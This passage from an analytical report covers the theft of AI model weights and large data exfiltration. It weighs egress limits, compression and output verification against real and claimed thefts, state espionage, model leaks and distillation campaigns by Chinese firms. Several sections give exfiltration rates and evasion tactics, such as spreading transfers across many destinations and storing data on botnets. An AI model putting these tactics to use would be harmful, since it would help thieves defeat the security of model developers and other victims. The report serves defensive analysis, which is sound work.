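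They did not test the watermark against someone deliberately trying to remove it. They also fine-tuned on far fewer tokens than a compressed model needs. Repairing the two Qwen2 models took between 50 million and a billion tokens, about 40 to 800 times as many, and compression had already altered the weights. A watermark that survives ordinary fine-tuning might not survive this kind of theft.

A watermark can't prevent theft, and it is useful only if the defender sees the stolen weights. A criminal who sells the model or posts it online risks letting the defender see it. An intelligence service that runs the model on its own closed network may never expose it, and would have little to fear from a lawsuit if it did. Watermarks therefore probably help more against criminals and commercial rivals than against states.

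### Making room for tighter limits

A company that sends less data to its customers can set a lower egress limit. Greenblatt proposed doing this by splitting the data centre in two. The inner part holds the valuable model, and both parts hold a copy of a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. When the valuable model answers a customer, the inner part sends the outer part only the information that the weaker model could not predict, and the outer part uses its copy of the weaker model to reconstruct the answer.

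Greenblatt thought this might shrink the output 100-fold. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues have since measured a reduction of about 11-fold on real chatbot conversations. A general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters compressed the text to 18% of its original size, and versions specialised by topic reached 9%. Customers would still receive exactly the same words. When the researchers first had the valuable model rewrite its answers as briefly as possible, the figure fell to between 3 and 4% on mathematics and coding problems.

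The accompanying post estimates how long a thief would need to steal a one-terabyte model from a company that sends out a terabyte of text a day. If the thief took over the entire outgoing connection, the theft would take a day without compression, 5 days if the company compressed its text with the general-purpose model, 10 with the specialised versions, and 20 with brief rewriting. These are worst cases. The company would presumably notice if none of its customers received an answer, so a thief who wanted to stay hidden could use only a small part of the connection and would need longer.

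The paper also tests a much more extreme method based on the game of twenty questions. A small model, Anthropic's Haiku, tries to solve a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. A larger model, Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Only the ten answers, or ten bits of data, have to leave the protected servers. Among problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve, this corrected 23 to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38% on harder ones.

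Those results make the method look better than it is. Haiku did almost as well when it answered its own questions, correcting 19% of the school mathematics problems compared with 23% when Opus answered. On a set of competition problems, it did better without Opus. Opus was also given the correct solutions, which it would not have in real use. According to the post, a reliable version could extend the worst case to 250 days, but the method is not ready for production.

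The type of output a service sends may matter more than how well it compresses text. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user of a text service receives about 30 kilobytes a day, so 100 million users would need 3 terabytes a day, slightly less than the size of the weights in the GPT-4 example. If each user also received an image and half an hour each of speech and video, the total would be about 116 petabytes a day. A daily limit that high would allow the weights to be sent out thousands of times. A company can avoid this by generating the video on separate servers and limiting the data sent between them and the servers that hold the language model.

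A company can also check whether its model's answers are genuine. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) had a separate trusted server work out what the model should have produced and flag answers that didn't match. On an open model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the share of output that could carry stolen data unnoticed to less than 0.5%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

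Compression also weakens these defences. A thief who shrank the model to 1/32 of its size would cut a 200-day theft to about six days. With brief rewriting, it would cut 20 days to 15 hours. The slowest thefts might still fail because the model would be out of date before the thief had all of it. A company gets the most protection by combining a low limit on outgoing data with checks on its output and a good chance of catching intruders who stay for long.

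### Which attackers gain most

Under a tight limit on outgoing data, compression mainly benefits an attacker who can stay hidden for months. At a gigabyte a day, a criminal who has a week before being noticed could take 7 gigabytes, about 6% of even the smallest file in the table, and part of a model is worth little. An attacker who can stay for four months could take the whole file. Without compression, neither would get the model, because the theft would take ten years and almost nobody can keep an operation hidden that long.

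A loose limit helps the criminal as well. At 100 megabits per second, transferring the uncompressed weights would take just over three days, long enough for a security team to react. Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size would cut that to two and a half hours.

Either attacker would then have to retrain the model. If this took 0.01% of the original training, as it did for the smaller Qwen2 model, the computing for GPT-4 would cost around $10,000, but nobody has shown that this would be enough for a model that large. Getting the equipment would be harder, because the usual way of retraining holds a full checkpoint of about 25 terabytes in memory. That takes at least dozens of the largest AI chips and people who know how to use them together. A well-funded criminal group could rent the chips but would have to run the stolen model on a supplier's machines. A state could use its own chips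 or those of a company in its country.

Compression therefore gives the most to an attacker with both patience and chips, and intelligence services are the likeliest to have both.

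## Thefts and leaks by attackers who were not identified

In February 2026 an unidentified seller using the name FlamingChina offered what it said were more than 10 petabytes of data from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, in northern China. This is one of the largest data thefts anyone has claimed. The calculations and experiments suggest that very large thefts favour states, but if this claim is true and no state was behind the theft, a small group can move and keep more data than ByteDance's entire multimodal training collection.

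### The Tianjin claim

The Tianjin centre opened in 2009 and runs large calculations for organisations that don't have their own supercomputer. It serves more than 6,000 clients, including science and defence agencies, according to Yee's April 2026 CNN report, *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*. An intruder might therefore reach the work of thousands of organisations at once.

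The data first appeared for sale on a criminal forum on 4 February, according to SpyCloud's *February Cybercrime Update* (2026). Two days later, FlamingChina posted samples on the messaging service Telegram. SpyCloud, a security company that collects stolen data to warn the victims, thinks the same person made both posts.

The samples came to a few gigabytes. NetAskari's *China's massive data leak of military secrets* describes reports, handbooks, radar test data and physics simulations. Many of the documents date from 2024 and 2025. One document, marked secret for ten years, is a test report on a bunker-busting bomb, with digital models of the targets. The samples also included screenshots of internal directories and user credentials. SpyCloud found a manual for the centre's computing cluster and a folder on stealth aircraft that included pirated simulation software.

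Two specialists who saw the samples, Dakota Cary and Marc Hofer, thought they were real. Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne who focuses on China, told CNN that they were exactly what he would expect from the centre, because their variety matched its range of clients. Hofer, the researcher behind NetAskari, wrote that "we don't know" whether the seller really had 10 petabytes.

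Hofer later reached someone on Telegram who claimed to be the hacker, and reported the conversation in an update (NetAskari, *NSCC hack*). This person said they had entered through a compromised remote-access system and used a botnet, a network of computers under their control, to copy the data out over about six months.

CNN could not verify where the data came from or whether the hacker's account was true, and two Chinese government bodies did not respond to its questions. *Alleged 10 Petabyte Data Theft From China's Tianjin Supercomputing Hub* (Underhill, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities had still not confirmed the breach as of 10 April. *Tianjin supercomputer breach* (Fliegerfaust, 2026), a post on an aerospace blog, reported that the centre's notices page did not mention it that day. No official confirmation or denial seems to have followed, and no researcher appears to have debunked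 the claim. The official silence is weak evidence either way, since a centre that does military work has reasons to say nothing whether or not it lost the data.

### What six months of copying would involve

The claim gives a size and a time, which is enough to work out the rate:

10,000 terabytes ÷ 182.5 days = about 55 terabytes a day

55 × 10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ 86,400 seconds = about 5 × 10^9 bits per second

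The thief would have had to copy 5 gigabits per second continuously for half a year. At that rate, copying the 3.6 terabytes of weights in the GPT-4 example would take about 95 minutes.

All of this is physically possible. The transfer would use half of a 10-gigabit connection, which is ordinary equipment for a large computing centre. The centre could plausibly have held 10 petabytes, since that is only 1.7 terabytes for each of its 6,000 clients. Hofer thought it might be most of the data on the servers.

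It is harder to believe that nobody noticed. According to Cary, the thief avoided notice by spreading the copying over many servers, since defenders are less likely to spot small amounts of data going to many places than a large amount going to one. He didn't consider the method especially clever. Hofer initially had trouble believing this part of the story and suspected that someone inside the centre had helped, because even a careless operator should eventually notice a constant outflow of this size.

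Spreading a transfer over many destinations does not reduce the total outgoing traffic. Anyone measuring the centre's total would have seen an extra 5 gigabits per second for six months, unless normal traffic was heavy enough to hide it. If the theft happened as described, the centre probably either was not monitoring the total or did not know its normal level. A hardware egress limit would have worked even if nobody was monitoring traffic, because sending out 10 petabytes at the gigabyte a day from the earlier examples would take more than 27,000 years.

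The thief would also have needed somewhere to put the data. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) quotes the malware archivist Vx-underground, who doubted the story partly because renting the cheapest kind of storage for 10 petabytes would cost about $43,000 a month. The supposed hacker told Hofer that the botnet stored the data as well as copying it. That would avoid the bill, but a single copy would fill 100,000 infected computers with 100 gigabytes free on each, or 1,000 hijacked servers with 10 terabytes free on each. The thief would need further copies because owners switch their computers off or clean them. Hofer saw screenshots of a storage system with about the right capacity, but he called them far from irrefutable proof.

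An attentive operator can detect and block an intrusion within days, as happened at another supercomputer. Intruders got into Fugaku, Japan's most powerful supercomputer, through a public status page between 10 and 13 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japan's most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked*. Fugaku's operator, the research institute Riken, noticed suspicious traffic on 12 November and had confirmed and blocked the break-in by 14 November. Riken then announced that the intruders might have taken research files, login details and the personal information of more than 4,000 users.

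If Tianjin had reacted as fast, a thief copying at the claimed rate would have had about four days before being stopped and would have taken 220 terabytes, or 2% of the alleged total. That amount is still 60 times the size of the GPT-4 example, so detecting a theft within days would not by itself protect model weights.

### Why genuine samples don't establish the total

A sample of 5 gigabytes would be one two-millionth of 10 petabytes. The seller chose its contents, so it shows the best of what they had and is little evidence of the rest. Someone who had broken into a few clients' accounts could have produced the same files. The screenshots of directories help to show that the seller was inside the system, but not that anyone copied the files.

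A buyer could test the claim by asking for files chosen at random from the full list. A seller who held only half of the data could supply all of 20 randomly chosen files about once in a million attempts. Nobody has reported such a test, and even a perfect result might mislead here, because the supposed hacker told Hofer in March that they still had access to the centre and could download damaged pieces again. If so, they could also have fetched whatever a buyer asked for. It would be strange for that access to have lasted through seven weeks of public advertising, which suggests that either the centre was remarkably inattentive or the seller was exaggerating.

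The reported prices are another reason for caution. SpyCloud reported that the first post offered everything for 10 Monero, a cryptocurrency, which it valued at about $320. Monero was trading at several hundred dollars a coin, so $320 looks like the price of one coin, and ten would have cost around $3,000. Hofer's account also gives a price of $3,000, but only for a look at the list of files. By April, according to the experts CNN spoke to, a limited preview cost thousands of dollars and full access hundreds of thousands.

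Hundreds of thousands of dollars is still cheap for the secrets of China's weapons designers, and is roughly what the hard drives to hold 10 petabytes would cost. Cary said that other leaks from China had sold very quickly, but FlamingChina told Hofer that negotiations with several parties were continuing. Buyers may have doubted the total too, or some of the most likely buyers may not have needed the data, since Cary suspected that many of the interested governments already had it.

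The evidence supports a real intrusion of unknown size. Hofer came to think the operation was more likely real than fake, but advised readers to treat all of it skeptically.

### Who could be selling, and who could use it

Nothing rules out a state as the seller. Vx-underground had never come across the name FlamingChina, and Hofer thought it was probably a temporary alias. An intelligence service that already had what it wanted, or that wanted to embarrass the Chinese government, could easily pose as a criminal seller. A service that wanted to keep collecting from the centre would be unlikely to offer the data publicly, because that could prompt the centre to cut off its access. Outsiders would also struggle to tell a criminal seller from an employee of the centre with a grievance.

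The seller could equally be a criminal whose customer is a state. Hofer told CNN that the size of the collection would make it attractive to intelligence services, because "only they probably have the capacity to work through all this data". His own experience gives this some support. Although he is a security researcher, he could not interpret many of the simulation files and was unsure whether one radar file showed anything more than clouds. Interpreting such material takes engineers in several fields and the specialised software that produced it.

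However, hardly anyone would need to work through all of it. An aircraft manufacturer would look only for a rival's wing designs. Even a buyer with no engineers could search for documents marked secret. Hofer's argument is strong for someone who wants to know everything the centre's clients were doing, but much weaker for someone searching for one thing by name.

A thief can leave the work of using the data to the buyer. A criminal group that can't read a radar file can still steal and sell it. So the difficulty of exploiting petabytes of data doesn't protect the victim much if the thief expects to find a buyer who can do it.

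### How much criminal groups have taken

The closest comparison is a theft from Telus Digital, a subsidiary of the Canadian telecommunications company Telus that does outsourced work for other businesses. ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it, claimed responsibility in March 2026. The group told Reuters it had taken at least 700 terabytes (*Telus says it is investigating hack of its systems*, carried by CNA). Other accounts, including ThaiCERT's *ShinyHunters Claims Theft of Up to 1 Petabyte of Data from Telus* (2026), give a range of up to a petabyte.

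This case is better documented than Tianjin because the victim has admitted the intrusion. TechRadar's *Telus Digital confirms breach* reports that the group used stolen credentials for the company's Google cloud account and demanded $65 million. But Telus did not say how much data it had lost, and Reuters could not verify the samples it received. The samples appeared to include call recordings, source code and FBI background checks, and to concern at least two dozen companies.

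The call recordings make a very large total plausible. Telephone audio traditionally takes 64 kilobits per second, or about 29 megabytes an hour, so 700 terabytes would hold 24 million hours of calls. Twenty thousand call-centre staff would produce that much in a year if each spent 1,200 hours on the phone. Copying it would take six and a half days at 10 gigabits per second, or 65 days at 1 gigabit. Cloud storage is built to deliver data at such speeds, and the transfer doesn't have to pass through the victim's office network, where someone might notice a slowdown.

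The claim is therefore credible, and if it is roughly right, a criminal group has already stolen as much data from one company as almost 200 copies of the GPT-4 example would contain. But the only source for the figure is the group itself, which was asking for $65 million and had a strong reason to exaggerate.

Smaller volumes are common. According to ThaiCERT's *Tata Electronics Confirms Cyberattack After World Leaks Claims Theft*, a group called World Leaks claimed to have taken about 1.4 terabytes from Nike in January 2026, and Nike opened an investigation. The claimed volume is nearly the size of the Kimi K3 download. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered a database that apparently held personal information on up to a billion Chinese citizens. BGR's *China Just Allegedly Suffered The Biggest Hack In The Country's History* puts it at 23 terabytes, more than six times the GPT-4 example. Yee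 notes that the database had been open to anyone on the internet for more than a year, so taking it required little or no hacking.

Victims rarely confirm how many bytes of data were stolen. In spring 2026, ShinyHunters stole data from Instructure, the company behind the teaching platform Canvas. Instructure confirmed that the thieves had taken names, email addresses, student numbers and messages. The group threatened to publish data on tens of millions of people, according to Krebs on Security's *Canvas Breach Disrupts Schools & Colleges Nationwide*. Privacy laws require companies to work out whose data they have lost, but generally don't require them to publish how many terabytes were taken, so most public figures for volume come from the thieves.

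In November 2026 an unidentified seller offered what they said were 46,000 employee records from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The seller said the whole archive was almost 7 gigabytes and asked for 3 bitcoin, or just under $200,000. TechRadar's *TSMC confirms cyberattack and data breach* (2026) reports that TSMC checked the exposed data and found that it matched records held by one of its cloud suppliers. The company's statement, as quoted there, does not include the volume of data.

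The TSMC seller wanted about $28,000 a gigabyte, while FlamingChina wanted a few cents a gigabyte. These are only asking prices, but they suggest that sellers don't price data by volume. A criminal looking for money has little reason to steal petabytes when a few gigabytes of bank details are worth as much to a buyer or to the victim. The shortage of confirmed petabyte thefts by criminals may therefore be due as much to a lack of motive as to a lack of ability.

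### AI models that have leaked

Unidentified people have also taken AI models, but none is known to have taken a frontier model. The three best-known cases date from 2022 to 2024.

In October 2022, someone stole image models from NovelAI, a small American company that sells AI tools for writing stories and drawing pictures. The company said the intruder had broken into its account on GitHub, a service where programmers store code, and into other repositories. The stolen files soon appeared online for anyone to download. The models were versions of Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, that NovelAI had trained further. Each was only a few gigabytes, which takes less than a minute to transfer at 1 gigabit per second.

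Meta announced its first LLaMA models in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them, so nobody had to break in to obtain them. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The four models have 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters and together take up about 236 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A household connection of 1 gigabit per second could send that in just over half an hour.

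The leaker of LLaMA used BitTorrent, where everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on to others, so the leaker had to upload the equivalent of only one full copy, however many people wanted it. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people had already copied them and were training their own versions. In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download its next model, Llama 2.

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model with 70 billion parameters on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an old Mistral model. The leaked copy was at most about a third of the original's 140 gigabytes because Mistral had given its customers a compressed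 version that was cheap to run.

Mensch also said that the copy carried a watermark, but he did not say whether the watermark had helped Mistral find the source. The company could examine the copy only because the leaker had posted it publicly, and by then anyone could download it.

Bandwidth made no difference in any of the three cases. Meta and Mistral had sent their models' weights to outsiders, so the weights' security depended on every recipient. An egress limit on Meta's servers would not have prevented the LLaMA leak, because Meta had authorised the transfers to researchers. Attackers did break into NovelAI, but its models were so small that only a very strict limit could have stopped the theft.

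The files were also far smaller than a current frontier model. The GPT-4 example is about 15 times the size of the four LLaMA models together, so transferring it over a household line would take eight hours instead of half an hour. The longer transfer would hardly have deterred someone who already had the files.

### Unidentified outsiders and the leading AI companies

In April 2026 Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Euronews (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that members of a private online group that looks for information about unreleased models got in through the systems of one of Anthropic's suppliers. They had tried several approaches, and once they had access they used the model regularly. Anthropic had found no evidence that the activity had reached its own systems.

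The group could therefore give the model tasks, but nothing suggests that it had the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. Even so, hobbyists had used a model that the company was deliberately keeping from the public. Such access might be enough for someone who needs a dangerous model for only a few days, and no limit on outgoing data would prevent it, because the connection exists to send answers to users.

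Shortly before, Anthropic had also exposed 500,000 lines of source code from Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). At 40 characters a line, that is about 20 megabytes. The leak revealed proprietary techniques and internal plans.

Attackers with no known link to a state have broken into large companies, stolen company data that the victims confirmed to be real, and spread the weights of models that were small or already shared with outsiders. They have probably also stolen terabytes at a time, since many groups claim to have done so and it requires little, although most of the exact figures come from the attackers themselves. The reported theft of hundreds of terabytes from Telus is plausible but unconfirmed, and the reported theft of 10 petabytes from Tianjin is much less certain.

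Nobody has publicly shown that an unidentified attacker has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. Given the thefts above, file size is probably not the reason. Thousands of employees and suppliers use the systems that hold customer records and call recordings every day, so one stolen password can open them. A company can keep its weights on far fewer machines and give far fewer people access. A theft may also have happened without becoming public, because the victim has nothing to confirm if the thief uses the model in secret.

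## Recorded espionage by states and their companies

Intelligence services have good reason to keep their thefts secret, so the public record of state espionage covers only operations that somebody detected and chose to disclose. Some of the best figures for how much data was stolen predate the current AI industry and come from *APT1* (2013), a report by the American security company Mandiant on a Chinese group it had followed across nearly 150 victims.

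### A Chinese army unit, 2006 to 2013

Mandiant concluded that the hacking group APT1 was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, based in Shanghai. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time. From 2006, APT1 broke into at least 141 organisations in 20 industries and stole hundreds of terabytes of data. One victim lost 6.5 terabytes of compressed data over ten months.

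That is almost twice the size of the weights in the GPT-4 example, but spread over ten months it is a trickle:

6.5 × 10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ (304 days × 86,400 seconds) = about 2 × 10^6 bits per second

At two megabits per second, less than half of what a high-definition video stream uses, copying 3.6 terabytes would take about 168 days. Mandiant found that the group kept access to a victim for 356 days on average, and in one case for four years and ten months. The average stay was therefore long enough to copy a large model of that size twice, at a speed almost any household connection supports.

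The total is also modest, averaging 7 to 33 megabits per second over seven years if "hundreds of terabytes" means 200 to 900. An ordinary business line could have carried everything Mandiant counted, although the state-owned carrier China Telecom had given the unit special fibre-optic connections on grounds of national defence. Mandiant believed it had seen only a small fraction of the group's activity, so the real total may have been much larger.

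A small group could not have matched the unit's staff, which Mandiant estimated from the size of its buildings at hundreds of people and perhaps thousands. The group ran more than 1,000 servers, and in January 2011 alone it broke into the networks of at least 17 new victims. Mandiant reasoned that the operation also needed linguists, industry experts to turn requests for information into tasks for the hackers, and staff to pass the results back to whoever had requested them. The group took blueprints, manufacturing processes, test results and price lists, and it returned to the same victims for months or years to collect more. Its targets included four of the seven industries that China's five-year plan had named as strategic. Among the five stages of a theft, the state's advantage lay in choosing what to steal and having someone ready to use it.

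Identifying the unit took years. In 2010 Mandiant wrote that there was no way to determine how far the Chinese government was involved in such attacks. A list of thefts by unidentified attackers compiled that year could therefore have included some by the Chinese army. By 2013 Mandiant had recorded the hackers logging in to their own servers 1,905 times, over 97% of the time from addresses in Shanghai. The only other explanation it offered, which it thought unlikely, was that a second well-funded, secret organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work close to the unit. A month before Mandiant published these findings, China's defence ministry had called such accusations "unprofessional and groundless". In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers with hacking American companies.

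The anonymous seller of the Tianjin data claimed to have 10 petabytes, at least ten times as much as Mandiant attributed to the unit over seven years and about 1,500 times what the unit took from that one victim. Investigators observed the 6.5 terabytes taken from the victim, whereas the 10 petabytes comes from a sales pitch. Companies also stored much less data in 2013. *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) called the unit one of the most prolific of the dozens of groups the company tracked, measured by the quantity of information stolen, so other state groups of the time probably took less. The largest volumes on record are claims by sellers and extortionists, while states stand out for how long they stay in a network and how carefully they choose what to steal.

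### Inside the telephone networks

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese group that broke into telephone and internet companies. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several carriers, stolen customers' call records, reached the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about surveillance that American courts had ordered. The White House soon counted nine American carriers among the victims. In January 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Sichuan Juxinhe, a Chinese company that it said was directly involved, so a contractor appears to have done at least part of the work. China has denied responsibility.

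None of this requires much bandwidth. If a call record takes 200 bytes, a year of records for a million people who each make ten calls or texts a day would take up 730 gigabytes, about half the size of the Kimi K3 download.

Criminals have stolen call records too. AT&T disclosed in July 2024 that someone had downloaded about six months of records, covering nearly all of its mobile customers, from its account with a cloud supplier. Those thieves copied stored records, whereas Salt Typhoon was inside the carriers' own networks, where it could pick out individuals and learn whom American investigators were watching. No criminal group is publicly known to have had such access to so many carriers at once. Few criminals would have much use for it, since the obvious buyer for a list of people under FBI surveillance is another government.

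Access to a telecom carrier would help a foreign service most at the start of a theft from an AI company. From call records, the service could learn which engineers work together, who is talking to a recruiter and who has relatives abroad. It might also be able to copy unencrypted data travelling between the company's sites, as GCHQ did with its cable taps.

### The Google engineer

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was committed by an employee, Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (January 2026), he took more than two thousand pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023 by uploading them to his personal Google Cloud account. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early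 2023 he was setting up his own company. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

Ding took designs for the supercomputers on which Google trains and runs its models, covering Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the indictment, which cites a document from his company saying of Google's platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

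Accounts differ on how much Ding copied. Mint reports that prosecutors cited more than 500 files at trial, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives more than 1,000, from the expanded indictment of 2025. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the total at about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. Some counts may cover everything he copied and others only the most sensitive part. As plain text, 14,000 pages would be about 42 megabytes, which would take about an hour to transfer under a limit of a gigabyte a day, and he had eleven months. He was also sending the files to Google's own cloud service, where an upload by a Google engineer would hardly have stood out.

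In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts in August, so descriptions of Ding as convicted of stealing for China's benefit are out of date. Those counts required proof that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had his application to a government programme in Shanghai that recruits technical talent, in which he wrote of helping China catch up in computing power. But he applied in late 2023, and according to the order quoted in Mint, the judge looked for evidence of what Ding knew or intended while he was copying the files, between May 2022 and April 2023.

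The trade-secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. In September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, above the recommended range of zero to six months. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

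Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling. If a disorganised employee could copy Google's supercomputer designs for eleven months, one with training and instructions from an intelligence service could presumably do at least as well. Prosecutors had a named defendant, his files and his pitches to investors, but they could not prove that he intended to help a state. Investigators of an anonymous intrusion usually have far less evidence.

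### Claims of theft from American AI companies

The most serious public allegations come from Harris and Harris (2025), whose firm, Gladstone AI, advises the US government on AI security. *America's Superintelligence Project* draws on interviews with more than 100 people, including researchers at leading AI companies and former intelligence officers. Harris and Harris write that all the leading American AI developers are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. They also repeat an allegation by company insiders, from their earlier investigation between 2022 and early 2024, that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

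TIME reported a more specific incident when the report came out in April 2025. National security officials and data-centre operators had told the brothers that attackers had stolen intellectual property from an AI data centre belonging to a top American technology company. The article does not identify the company, the date or the attackers. The stolen material could have been anything from a wiring diagram to a complete model, and the attackers could have been a criminal group. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, pointed out to TIME that gangs had already stolen intellectual property from Nvidia.

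The rest of the evidence is indirect. One researcher told Harris and Harris about a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because "probably all of our [stuff] is being spied on". He seems to have been guessing. To show that such worries were justified, Harris and Harris list several Chinese operations, including phishing aimed at OpenAI employees, the Ding case, intrusions at broadband providers and the theft of private data used to train models. They also mention a Chinese state-backed group that obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft and used it to access Microsoft customers' data. These examples show that China tries to gain access and sometimes succeeds, but none of them is a theft of weights.

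Much of the published report is redacted, and the redacted parts could contain stronger evidence. The brothers may also have kept quiet about the data-centre theft to protect their sources. OpenAI told TIME that it was unclear what the claims about its security referred to and that they appeared outdated. The allegation deserves to be taken seriously because the people making it had unusual access, but outsiders cannot check it. It does not justify claiming that a particular model has been stolen.

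### Why silence is weak evidence

Neither case is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a state, because Ding took documents and Harris and Harris do not name a stolen model. This is reassuring only to the extent that such thefts would become public.

Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a state has or has not stolen the weights of a leading model, and that one such theft in ten would become public. The lack of a public case should then lower their estimate only slightly:

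(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47%

If nine in ten thefts became public, the same calculation would give 9%. The starting figure of 50% is only an illustration, but the pattern holds for any other.

State thefts are probably much closer to the first case. A victim has to notice a theft before it can disclose it, and Unit 61398 stayed inside its victims' networks for almost a year on average. Privacy laws that force companies to report stolen customer data generally do not cover model weights, so a victim that does notice may keep the theft secret. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that someone had broken into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI. The intruder had taken no customer data, and executives believed that he was a private individual with no ties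 to a foreign government. A government that learns of a theft by spying on the thief also has a reason to keep it secret, because disclosure could expose the spying.

Some people inside AI companies seem to have treated the lack of visible copies as stronger evidence against theft than it is. The Washington Times (2024) reported a story that Edouard Harris had heard from an insider, in which a security official at an AI company said Chinese theft was not a concern because no model resembling the company's own had appeared in China. The story is second-hand at best, but the reasoning it describes is flawed. Checking for similar models would catch a thief who released the stolen model under a new name, but not an intelligence service that used it for hacking or analysis on a closed network, or a developer that studied it privately.

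The lack of a public case is not evidence of theft either, since a perfectly secret theft and no theft at all would both leave no public trace. In the calculation above, this lack can lower the estimate by a little or a lot, but never raise it. A claim that states already have the weights needs positive evidence, such as a copy of the model, a defector's account or records of the transfer.

### Copying a model through its answers

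Chinese AI companies have also been copying American models without taking any files. They do this through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers noticed as early as 2024 that people allegedly affiliated with the Chinese company DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US companies' AI models. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes billions of tokens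 taken over millions of requests since at least late 2024, and calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

The most detailed counts come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which attributes campaigns against its Claude models to seven Chinese developers. The table lists the five developers for which Anthropic reports a total, with Z.AI under its Chinese name, Zhipu. An exchange is one request and the model's answer.

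| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

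Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or up to about 850 per account. It sought to extract Claude's reasoning, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. This text is valuable for training because a model trained on it can learn the method as well as the result. Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of the reasoning, but several of the companies found ways to extract more.

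Anthropic competes with all of these companies and says it is their victim, so it has a stake in how the numbers look. Outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to each company. The agencies' advisory supports Anthropic's account in general terms but gives only rough quantities.

### The bandwidth distillation needs

A token of English text takes about four bytes, so a billion tokens is about 4 gigabytes, and the agencies' "billions of tokens" would fit on a memory stick. Anthropic does not give the length of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. At 1,000 tokens each, they would hold about 600 gigabytes, an average of 0.6 megabits per second over three months. At 10,000 tokens each, which long programming tasks can reach, they would hold 6 terabytes, an average of about 6 megabits per second. Unit 61398 was working in roughly that range more than a decade earlier.

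An egress limit does not help against someone posing as a customer. On the same assumptions, Alibaba's campaign would have received between 12 and 120 gigabytes even on its busiest day, at most 4% of the 3 terabytes a day that Brown and colleagues estimate for a text service with 100 million users. A provider has to look at how its accounts behave. The agencies recommend watching for accounts that run day and night without a human user's pauses, and for coordinated groups of accounts.

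Money is a bigger obstacle than bandwidth, but not a prohibitive one. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 151 billion tokens of output would cost about $3.8 million, and shared subscriptions and stolen credentials can reduce the bill. Whoever collects the output also needs enough chips and engineers to train a competitive model on it, which rules out nearly all criminal groups.

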